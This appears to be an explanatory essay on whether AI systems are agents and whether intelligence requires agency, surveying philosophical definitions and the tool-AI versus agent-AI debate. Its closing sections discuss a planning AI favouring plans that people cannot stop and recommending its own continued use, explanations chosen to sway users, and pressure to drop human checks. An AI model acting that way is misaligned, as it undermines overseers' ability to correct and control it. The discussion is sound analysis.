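An agent can score high on some dimensions and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, has very little efficacy but scores high on everything else. The exception is goal-directedness, which Dung thinks the other four dimensions presuppose. A robot that chose its movements at random would move by itself and might knock things over, but it would not be an agent because it would have no goals.

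On this account, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore can't be ranked. For example, a bacterium starts moving by itself, while an AI agent waits for someone to give it a task, but only the AI agent can plan, so neither has more agency overall.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, also suggests thinking in dimensions instead of searching for a canonical definition. *Agency from a causal perspective* counts eight dimensions to Dung's five, and describes satellite navigation as somewhat goal-directed, though it has no drive to preserve itself. Dung justifies the choice of five by its usefulness, and doesn't claim to have settled whether agency really has that structure. Dung's efficacy dimension already looks dated, because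 it gives a low score to systems that act only in a virtual environment, but an AI agent that changes a hospital's booking software affects patients without touching anything physical.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about the long-term future of AI, divides agency into four parts that different things can supply: goals, implementation capacity, situational awareness and planning capacity. Someone who wants a cup of tea has a goal. Their hands and legs provide implementation capacity, knowing where the kettle is belongs to situational awareness, and planning capacity lets them work out that they should go downstairs and put the kettle on. One person usually has all four, but a spade supplies only implementation capacity, a company may hire consultants to do its planning, and a doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals.

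In the overnight database job, the programmer supplies the goal. The language model does the planning and brings a lot of general knowledge. The company's files and the test results provide the rest of the situational awareness, and the harness and the software it operates carry out the actions. The model is only one part of this system, so when two people disagree about whether "the AI" is an agent, one may mean the model alone and the other the model with its harness and its assignment.

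### Agency as a status that others grant

Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status rather than a property of an individual model. People attribute it to one another, and sometimes to other things, when they hold them answerable for what they do. Nearly all the accounts above, including those that allow for degrees of agency, assume that it is a property of the individual model.

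Part of the case comes from anthropology. In some languages, such as Samoan, the grammar of a sentence can show whether the speaker regards someone as an agent, so researchers can record who counts as one and in what situations. Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others didn't.

Timaite and Castelle then examine six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research, including Russell and Norvig's. They check each for flexibility, which covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. They also check for accountability, meaning that others can evaluate the agent's behaviour and that the agent has entitlements and obligations. All six definitions include control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any accountability, in the form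 of an expectation that agents return favours. They conclude that the idea of agency in this research is incoherent. They also think this idea is convenient for companies, which can blame a failure on the "agent" they sold.

They propose asking whether a user would blame one of today's AI agents for failing, accept its explanation as a real answer for its conduct, or give it a present and expect one back. They argue that AI agents have no agency in the relational sense to the extent that these responses sound absurd.

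One reply to this starts from a problem that Barandiaran and colleagues raised in 2009 about letting an observer decide where a system begins and ends. The observer must also be an agent, and if another observer has to confer that status, the explanation never finishes. Timaite and Castelle could answer that the members of a community recognise each other, so nobody has to come first. But recognising somebody and holding them to account already takes abilities that a stone lacks and wouldn't gain if everyone called it an agent. Timaite and Castelle themselves define flexibility as a list of such abilities.

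The best reply is therefore to separate the abilities from the status. Timaite and Castelle point out that California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars, and they treat this permission as a licence for a limited kind of agency. Revoking a permit changes what a car may do, but not how well it can stop for a pedestrian. Timaite and Castelle are right that nobody will find agency by examining a model if "agency" means the status, but wrong if it means the abilities. Their warning about blame holds in both cases, because a system's abilities don't determine who should pay for the damage it does.

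### A thermostat, a chatbot and a coding agent

The table applies the main definitions to three systems. The coding agent is the kind of AI agent programmers use in 2026. It reads a company's files, writes and runs code, and keeps correcting the code for hours.

| Definition of an agent | Thermostat | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses and acts (Russell and Norvig) | Yes | Yes, through text | Yes |
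| Interactive, autonomous and adaptable (Floridi and Sanders) | No | Disputed | Mostly |
| Usefully predictable from goals and beliefs (Dennett) | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Maintains itself and has norms of its own (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Acts on beliefs and desires (List) | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Reflects on its reasons and endorses or rejects them (Dung) | No | Doubtful | Disputed |

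The chatbot does nothing until someone types a prompt, so Dung holds that it lacks even minimal autonomy. Wissuchek and Zschech call it autonomous because, once prompted, it produces the whole answer without step-by-step guidance. Both sides agree about what the chatbot does but disagree about whether that counts as autonomy.

Wissuchek and Zschech combine the conditions from *Defining Agency* with Floridi and Sanders's and conclude that large models meet every condition on the merged list. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the original conditions to ChatGPT and conclude that it fails individuality and normativity outright and meets interactional asymmetry at most in part. The conclusions differ because Wissuchek and Zschech left individuality off their list and took normativity to mean that goals guide the system's behaviour, even if its users set those goals.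 Barandiaran and Almendros require the norms to come from the system itself, and ChatGPT's come from its training.

Some of the evidence in *Transforming Agency* is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros write that a language model never notices its mistakes unless somebody prompts it to, and that it was too early to say whether such systems could even operate as if they were agents. Coding agents now find and repair many of their own errors by running tests. But this doesn't make them agents under the original definition, because a system can repair code without having anything of its own at stake in whether the code works.

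Setting a model up as a coding agent makes more difference to whether it has beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) points out that a simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan thinks we can gradually be less cautious about the word "belief" as a system gains ways to check what it says against the world. A coding agent can't look into a pot either, but it can run a program to see whether it works, and try a different approach if it doesn't.

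David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, takes a middle position. At a symposium in Dennett's honour in October 2025, according to Tufts Now, he said that people who talk to a language model are talking to "a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". A natural reading is that these states explain behaviour as beliefs and desires do, while the prefix leaves open whether they are real beliefs and desires. Chalmers also said that the quasi-agent is a thread of instances of a neural network. This is an answer to Barandiaran and Almendros, who find it hard to say whether "the system" is the text, the network or the hardware underneath. If Chalmers is right, a model holding a million conversations is a great many quasi-agents rather than one.

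People who deny that AI has agency mostly mean something more demanding than thin agency. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems lack genuine agency, partly because they operate within the rigid boundaries of objectives that people programmed into them. *AI Narrative Breakdown* similarly says that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. These points count against the idea that a system's goals are its own, but they are compatible with a coding agent selecting its actions to reach a goal, which is all that thin agency requires. Someone who describes AI as agency without intelligence, as Floridi does, can accept both points.

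*AI Narrative Breakdown* also argues against AI agency on the grounds that AI systems behave deterministically except where developers build in randomness. But if determinism ruled out agency, people would have to settle whether the brain is deterministic before they could call each other agents. List argues that even free will doesn't require a system's underlying algorithms to be indeterministic.

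Some disagreements remain even after people say which definition they are using. Whether a coding agent can reflect on its reasons is partly a question of fact, and Dung suggests looking for evidence in the system's explicit reasoning, its internal representations and tests of whether it can monitor its own thinking. Systems already do something like reflection in Constitutional AI, a training method that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, in which developers write principles and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. The principles come from the developers, but people also get most of theirs from parents and teachers, so a principle can be someone's own even if it came from others. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that people make principles their own by living by them, because a person's identity consists of habits that their actions sustain. A language model,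 on their view, doesn't depend on its own activity to exist.

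## Whether intelligence requires agency

Claim 2, that whatever is intelligent is an agent, has two readings. The weak one is that anything intelligent has thin agency, and the strong one is that it has thick agency, with goals of its own that it can question. The strong reading matters more to the puzzle because a thing with goals of its own can't be a mere tool.

Which reading is true depends on what "intelligent" means, and experts have never agreed on a definition. Chollet notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that two dozen prominent psychologists gave somewhat different definitions when researchers asked them in 1986.

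### Achieving goals

McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", without specifying whose goals they have to be. On this definition, a stronger arm may help a robot achieve more goals, but it doesn't make the robot more intelligent. McCarthy added that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence, in varying kinds and degrees. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he tied intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them.

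Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) states a similar idea mathematically. Its informal version is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

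An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions.
- $\mu$ is one environment, such as a game or a maze.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
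- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

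Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with weight 1/2 and a more complex one with weight 1/4. Policy A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Policy B scores 0.4 and 0.8.

$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.2) = 0.50$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.8) = 0.40$$

A is therefore more intelligent than B on this measure. With equal weights, B would rank higher, because its average score is 0.60 and A's is 0.55. So the choice of weights can decide the ranking, and not everyone accepts Legg and Hutter's choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

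The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can compute $K$ for every environment, so nobody can calculate a system's exact score. Legg and Hutter can still compare some systems. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in one environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher.

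In the definition, an "agent" is any rule that turns a history of observations, rewards and actions into a next action. Even a program that prints the digits of a number whatever happens around it counts, though it doesn't have even thin agency, because its outputs don't tend towards anything. A high score does require thin agency, since the agent has to choose actions that bring reward in many different environments, but it doesn't require thick agency.

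The measure takes no account of goals that an agent sets for itself. The reward comes from the environment because, as Legg and Hutter explain, an agent with full control over its rewards could award itself the maximum. A gifted poet who found the rewards pointless and wrote verse instead would get a low score. Legg and Hutter also allow that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective. They set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. That is a good reason to measure intelligence through goals, but it doesn't show that intelligence consists in pursuing them.

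### Learning quickly and knowing a lot

Other definitions mention neither an agent nor a goal. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes Marvin Minsky's definition, "the ability to solve hard problems". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

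José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test is a formal test of intelligence that requires no action beyond giving answers. Test-takers supply the missing item in sequences such as "a, d, g, j", where the next letter is m, and the test grades each sequence by a computable measure of its complexity. Legg and Hutter object that the test is passive, and that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". They are probably right about success, but a spectator can still be insightful. A language model in pre-training is in much the same position as someone taking the C-Test, because it predicts the next item without affecting what comes after.

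In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then a Google researcher, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He distinguishes this from skill, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. We can infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess, since nobody is born knowing the game and the person must have learned it using abilities that apply to many other tasks. The same inference fails for a chess program, which may have acquired its skill in another way.

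Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The first version stayed difficult for AI systems for several years, but according to *PotARCin* (2026) the latest reasoning models score close to the maximum on it, and harder versions have followed.

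*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) emphasises breadth instead, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its framework follows a leading psychological theory of human abilities and gives equal weight to ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. The paper scored two models that are now old, GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent, and gave both zero for the ability to store new long-term memories.

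Hendrycks and colleagues include planning in their list of abilities and define it as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. The test-taker has to devise the plan, but doesn't have to want the goal or carry out the plan. They also leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. A system could therefore get full marks by answering questions well, even if it did nothing between them.

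*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, finds that Chollet's definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals. It adds that neither his definition nor psychological definitions settle whether performing tasks on request is enough. If it isn't, some kind of agency might also be needed, but these definitions only leave that possibility open and don't require agency. The comparison also warns that Chollet's tests may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle, and a speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiently. Both doubts are reasonable, so something in the everyday idea might still require thick agency.

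### An argument for thick agency

The best materials for such an argument come from two places. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked how much of what we call intelligence "presupposes the rest of human nature". More recently, Joyce Chai and Peter Railton argued in *Agency in Humans and AI* that intelligence grows through action. Neither source defends the strong reading of claim 2, but together they suggest the following argument:

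1. Anything intelligent can cope with situations that nobody prepared it for.
2. To cope with a new situation, it has to judge which similarities to earlier ones matter and which generalisations to trust.
3. Those judgements require an understanding of purposes, and only something with purposes of its own can understand them.
4. It can gain this understanding only by acting and learning from the results.
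5. Anything that learns flexibly by acting has to be able to revise its goals as well as its methods.

If all five are true, anything intelligent has purposes of its own, acts on them and can revise them, which is close to thick agency.

Chollet would accept premise 1, as would Legg and Hutter. Someone who calls a chess computer intelligent would reject it, because a chess computer can only play chess. Minsky's definition allows us to call a chess computer intelligent, since chess is hard. The argument therefore doesn't apply to every sense of "intelligent", though it could apply to the more demanding ones.

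To support premise 2, Putnam's *Much Ado About Not Very Much* borrows an example from Nelson Goodman. As far as anyone knows, nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit, which seems to support the generalisation that people who enter Emerson Hall don't speak Inuit. Yet nobody expects an Inuit speaker to lose the language by going in. Goodman explained that a better-established generalisation, that people don't lose a language by entering a new place, overrides the first. Putnam replies that even a child would know which generalisation to trust, without having counted the cases for either, and he suspects that this knowledge may be innate. Premise 2 looks sound except perhaps in relatively closed fields such as proving theorems in pure mathematics, which Putnam grants might not need so much background knowledge.

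The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Putnam points out that knives don't all look alike, but people make them all to cut or stab. To see what knives have in common, a system must therefore be able to attribute purposes to people. Putnam suggests that humans do this with an inborn ability to put themselves in other people's shoes, which lets them attribute to others any purpose they could attribute to themselves.

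But attributing a purpose is different from having one. A chatbot can identify what an unfamiliar kitchen gadget is for, and it won't predict that a visitor to Emerson Hall will forget a language. Putnam thought AI researchers could either write all the background knowledge into a machine, which would take generations, or build a device that learned it from people, as a child does. Language models get it mostly from text that people have already written. Their intelligence would then presuppose a great deal of human nature, but that human nature seems to come from the people who wrote the text, and the models themselves needn't have human purposes.

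A defender of premise 3 could answer that chatbots produce the right words about knives without understanding what knives are for. The philosopher John Searle made a similar objection with his "Chinese room", a system that gives suitable replies in Chinese although the person working inside it doesn't understand the language. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding either affects performance, in which case their measure will detect it, or has no practical importance. This should satisfy people who define intelligence by performance, but not those who think understanding is what makes a performance intelligent, for whom premise 3 remains open.

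Putnam did not claim to have shown that machine intelligence was impossible. When Dennett, writing in the same issue of *Daedalus*, complained about critics who were sure they could dismiss AI on "general principles", Putnam added a note denying that he had offered such a proof. He wrote that nobody yet had an interesting idea of how a general learning strategy might work, and that the journal should wait for one before publishing an issue on AI. Pre-training on text is a good candidate for such an idea.

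Chai and Railton provide the support for premise 4. Whenever a system acts on an expectation, it also tests that expectation, because the result may prove it wrong. They argue that adjusting to such surprises is part of what makes an ability to solve problems the system's own, rather than the result of luck or someone else's manipulation. They add that agency and intelligence had to evolve together in nature. A sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system, can swim towards light and find a place to anchor on a reef. Later animals solved a wider range of problems in a wider range of places. Their AI example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it improved as they removed human input.

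These examples show that acting is a good way to learn, but premise 4 requires it to be the only way. A language model in pre-training learns without changing the text it predicts. Chai and Railton also mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and concede that people typically don't consider it an agent, because it only predicts. If AlphaFold is intelligent, premise 4 is false.

The premise also treats how a system became intelligent as part of what intelligence is. Suppose someone copies AlphaZero's trained network and uses the copy only to rate positions, while a person chooses the moves. The copy doesn't act or learn, but its ratings are as good as the original's. Chai and Railton could answer that a system that has stopped learning will do badly in new conditions. That would make the copy less intelligent by Chollet's standard, but it could still be very good at judging chess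 positions.

In support of premise 5, Chai and Railton observe that people and animals change their final goals as well as their plans, and that fixed responses make an animal less able to adapt. AlphaZero is a problem for this premise too, because it found new moves without considering whether winning was worthwhile.

Still, an assistant that never questioned its instructions would sometimes do stupid things. If someone asks it to book the cheapest flight to a conference, and that flight lands a day after the conference ends, an intelligent assistant should object. But it can do this by comparing the instruction with what the user is trying to achieve, without any view about whether the conference is worth attending. So it can question an instruction without having goals of its own.

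The argument therefore doesn't establish the strong reading, at least if performance is the test of intelligence. Chai and Railton don't need that reading. They see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has some claim to agency, so the agency they connect with intelligence includes very simple forms.

### Barak's forklift and Floridi's separation

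In May 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a counterexample to claim 2. His post *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, on the blog Windows on Theory, compares intelligence with physical strength. Barak is much weaker than the strength athlete Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke, but when he drives a forklift he is stronger than she is. Barak concludes that if strength is a matter of what one can do with it, it makes sense to treat it as a property of a whole system, whose parts can come from different places.

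He thinks a language model could supply intelligence in the same way. Developers had used the vast majority of GPT models' computing power to train them to continue text, and many problems are special cases of that task. A model could therefore become arbitrarily intelligent while remaining "a generic problem-solver" with no agency. Any agent could then use the model's intelligence, including an artificial agent created through further training or a suitable prompt.

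One objection comes from Barak's analogy. If intelligence belongs to the whole system, then perhaps only the person and the model together are intelligent. That system contains an agent, so it is no counterexample to claim 2. But a forklift's maximum load is the same whoever drives it. Likewise, if the same person gets correct answers from one model and wrong answers from another, the difference is in the models, so some of the intelligence must belong to the model.

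The argument from computing power is weaker. A short period of post-training could change a model's tendencies far more than the computing power it uses would suggest, just as a forklift with a small autopilot no longer needs a driver. Barak allows for this when he says that developers can make an agent out of GPT. His point still holds for a model that only answers questions, but it can't show that a coding agent built on the same model lacks agency.

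Barak uses "agency" to mean choosing one's own goals instead of following goals already set. The forklift is therefore an example of intelligence without thick agency. It provides little evidence about the weak reading of claim 2, because a model that reliably turns questions into correct answers may have thin agency.

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, seems to say the opposite about the same systems, writing that "we have liberated agency from intelligence" because AI systems can act successfully without understanding, reflecting on or grasping anything. He says a sea wave also affects the world but can't learn to have a better effect, whereas ChatGPT can, because its developers improved its answers with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

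Some of his evidence is dated. He reported that ChatGPT failed when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and he called such systems brittle. But his main claim doesn't depend on such errors, because in his view a system could answer every question correctly and still understand none of them. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, makes the same claim without citing errors. It says that AI systems solve problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning".

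Floridi denies claim 1, but claim 2 can still be true if he is right, because his examples are agents that aren't intelligent. Those examples would refute the converse of claim 2, that every agent is intelligent, but bacteria were arguably already a counterexample to that.

The disagreement between Barak and Floridi is mostly about words:

| | "Intelligence" means | "Agency" means | Language models have |
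|---|---|---|---|
| Barak | Being able to solve problems | Choosing one's own goals | Intelligence without agency |
| Floridi | Understanding and reasoning | Acting successfully and learning to do better | Agency without intelligence |

Both could be right, since a system might solve problems and improve with training without understanding anything or choosing its goals. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Francesco Striano makes part of this point about Floridi, saying that whether solving problems counts as intelligence probably depends on how we define intelligence.

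Agreeing on definitions would still leave open whether a model understands anything. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* denies that the models lack intelligence but questions whether they are agents, arguing that an agent should be something that things can be "up to". Barandiaran and Almendros also refuse to call them agents, and they consider the phrase "agency without intelligence" dangerous.

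### Toasters and chocolate rabbits

A tool can also do a job that used to require intelligence without being intelligent itself. Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, imagines that people once made toast by holding bread near a fire, watching it and adjusting the distance. A toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable source of heat for the right time. A self-cleaning oven gets very hot, so nobody has to recognise different kinds of dirt and plan how to remove them. A chocolate mould, which nobody would call artificial intelligence, replaces the knowledge a sculptor needs to carve a chocolate rabbit, because the mould already has the rabbit's shape.

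Katja Grace distinguishes flexible intelligence, which someone applies at the time, from an inflexible system that happens to be just what the job needs. She says that such a tool might "embody" intelligence, or that intelligence went into making it. If the job comes up often, the inflexible system can be worth making. Chollet makes a similar distinction about chess programs. He thinks people who call a program intelligent may be confusing the program with the intelligence of the researchers who made it.

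Grace's cases are therefore a reason to be careful about inferring intelligence from results, because a machine may not need intelligence to do a task that takes intelligence when a person does it. A sceptic could say that a language model is like a vast version of the rabbit mould, with human knowledge pressed into it by training. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of this, a machine that passes as a person in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table.

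Legg and Hutter say they would count the machine as highly intelligent, however absurd its method, if the table worked in a wide enough range of environments. It would not be highly intelligent under Chollet's definition, because the table contains plenty of skill but never acquires any. Chollet seems closer to what most people mean by intelligence, because the machine couldn't answer a question that the table's makers had left out.

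The rabbit mould makes only one shape, but a language model can write a working program for a purpose that nobody had in mind when they trained it. The ARC puzzles are meant to test for this ability, though a correct answer to one isn't conclusive. *PotARCin* therefore tests whether a system that solves a puzzle has learned the rule well enough to use it in closely related tasks.

### What each sense of "intelligent" implies

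The senses of "intelligent" differ in how much agency they require:

| Sense of "intelligent" | Example | Agency it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Made with intelligence | Toaster | None in the thing itself |
| Very good at certain tasks | AlphaFold, chess program | Thin at most |
| Good at a wide range of tasks, or quick to learn new ones | A system with a high score from Legg and Hutter, Chollet or Hendrycks and colleagues | Thin at most |
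| Able to understand and reflect | Human adult | Much of thick agency |

"Thin at most" leaves open whether AlphaFold has thin agency or none, and the answer depends on what counts as a goal. AlphaFold uses information about a protein to predict its structure, and the prediction is usually close to the real one. If accuracy is its goal, it has thin agency, and so does almost anything else that is reliably good at a task with varied inputs. The weak reading of claim 2 is then true, but nearly trivial. If accuracy is only the standard people use to judge its output, AlphaFold is intelligent without being an agent in any sense, and even the weak reading is false. The first interpretation is slightly better, because training adjusted the network until its outputs met that standard, although ordinary usage favours the second.

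The last row comes closest to supporting the strong reading. A system that reflects on its reasons and accepts or rejects them has the most demanding part of thick agency. It might not have all of it, because it seems possible, though strange, to understand everything and want nothing. But claim 1 is also most doubtful in this sense of intelligence. METR's finding that models can complete a week's worth of human work is evidence of intelligence in the second and third senses. To infer from this that a system has plans of its own, someone would have to show that the work required understanding of Floridi's kind and that this understanding came with goals.

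## Whether intelligent tools turn into agents

If performance is the test of intelligence, a thing can be intelligent without having goals of its own. Such tools could still be rare, just as steam-powered cars are possible but hardly anyone makes them. Or their owners could keep upgrading them until they became agents. In either case, the phrase "intelligent tool" wouldn't be contradictory, but it might describe few of the systems people use.

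### Calculate and display, or calculate and execute

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed an early version of the idea with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). In May 2012 he included it in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of AI more intelligent than people and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part.

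Karnofsky compares two programs that begin in the same way. Each uses the data it has to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. They differ in what happens next:

- The tool displays the best action in a form the user can understand, along with its likely effects and the main alternatives.
- The agent carries out the best action.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky says the program has no overall quantity it tries to maximise, and so nothing that would lead it to trick anyone. It may misinterpret a question and put the wrong route at the top, but that is an error, not manipulation. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as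 easily have listed its top answers with a score for each.

Karnofsky thought that artificial general intelligence could work like this too, and that people would be much safer if it did, because they could inspect a plan before anyone acted on it. He wrote that tool AI "ought to be our default picture" of general AI, because practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. If so, programmers could always leave out the instruction to carry one out.

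Karnofsky answered several objections. One was that a program may have to collect data to score its options, and collecting data is a way of acting. He replied that a tool would take its existing data as fixed and could suggest how to collect more if that would help. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He thought the remedy was security against reckless programmers, but that doesn't deal with ordinary companies whose customers would rather have software that finishes the job.

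### Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2012 *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disputed the claim about ordinary software. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act without approval. Yudkowsky thought people overestimate the share of software that gives advice because that is the software they see.

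He also examined how a planning program would work. Karnofsky had sketched one that checks every possible action, but even Google Maps can't check every route. Route planners can use methods such as A* search, which explores the most promising paths first, and some faster versions guarantee only that the answer is within a known factor of the best. Programs need such shortcuts even more for harder problems. Anyone can work out what a series of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but producing a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves took about 30 years of research. A system that planned better than people would have to do original research of this kind, so its answers would depend on methods that its users might not understand.

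This makes the display step difficult. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If the program must instead give explanations that people can follow, it needs a standard for choosing among them. If the standard is how users react, the program is selecting its words for their effect on people. A standard of accuracy can also go wrong, because a report that a patient will soon die might lead the patient to give up and die, making the report accurate.

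Stuart Armstrong came to a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He argued that the criteria for a good summary take the place of the goals that programmers would have to give an agent. He added that people abandon a plan halfway if they don't like where it is going, so a program that rates plans by their results will favour plans that nobody can or wants to stop. Most plans also work better if a highly intelligent AI supervises them. The program would therefore tend to recommend its own continued use, even if it had no preference about being used.

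Karnofsky responded in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply by proposing that the display be a fixed procedure with no goal of its own. His test case was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward. Karnofsky imagined a program that would calculate AIXI's policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but have no instructions for carrying it out. People would inspect the policy and adjust the program until the results looked safe.

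Yudkowsky replied that AIXI makes its predictions by combining a vast number of programs, which may represent the world in ways no person would recognise, so there is nothing readable to print. A question about a plan's effects is also hard to answer, because every plan has far too many effects to list. Someone who asks about a plan to rescue their grandmother from a burning house may want to know that it would destroy her music collection, but not want to hear about every file that changes in the computer's memory. The program has to know what people care about in order to leave out the right effects.

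Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't think as its users do either, yet its map shows them what they need to know. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the winning entry in Netflix's competition for recommending films, which blended 107 algorithms. He thought it would be much harder to find out why that entry recommended anything.

Both had a point, so designers of tool AI face an awkward choice. A fixed display is unlikely to manipulate anyone, but it may not make a complicated plan intelligible. A display that adapts to its readers explains more, but something has to select the explanation for its effect on them. Chatbots are adaptive. The same model produces the answer and the explanation, and developers train it partly on people's ratings, although fluent text that is wrong can easily mislead raters.

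None of this shows that a planning program will start carrying out its plans. Yudkowsky allowed that such a program might be the best option, and denied only that it was obviously the best or safe by default. His argument suggests that an intelligent tool would probably have thin agency, because it would choose its words to achieve something, but it could still leave people to carry out its plans.

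By 2016 Karnofsky had become less confident in tool AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that with reinforcement learning it might be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He also now thought it was extremely hard to see how the latest systems reached their answers. He still saw some potential in tool AI, but also a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

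### Whether acting makes AI more valuable

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the most direct case that tools will give way to agents. Part of the case is economic, since people seldom want advice for its own sake. A traveller asks for a route in order to get somewhere, and might prefer not to have to drive. A tip about a share that is underpriced for a few microseconds is useless to an investor who has to read it before trading.

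Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule about the gain from speeding up one part of a process, to show what waiting for people costs:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{k}}$$

- $h$ is the share of the original time that people take.
- $k$ is the number of times faster that the AI's share of the work becomes.

Suppose a job takes ten minutes, five for a program to propose something and five for a person to check it, so that $h$ is 0.5. If the program becomes ten times faster, the job takes 5.5 minutes, a speed-up of about 1.8. Without the person, it would take half a minute. As long as the person still takes five minutes, the speed-up never reaches 2, however fast the program gets. Improving the program therefore makes it more tempting to stop checking its work.

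This argument works only if checking takes up a large part of the process. It does in high-frequency trading, but not in testing a new drug. If doctors spend a week reviewing a proposal before a three-year trial, skipping the review saves less than 1 per cent of the time.

For tools to turn into agents, human checks must also do more harm than good, by adding delays or mistakes. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of people and computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from moves that the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. But chess is an easy case, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a lost game harms nobody. Where a mistake could kill someone, a check can be worth the delay even if it rarely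 catches anything. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

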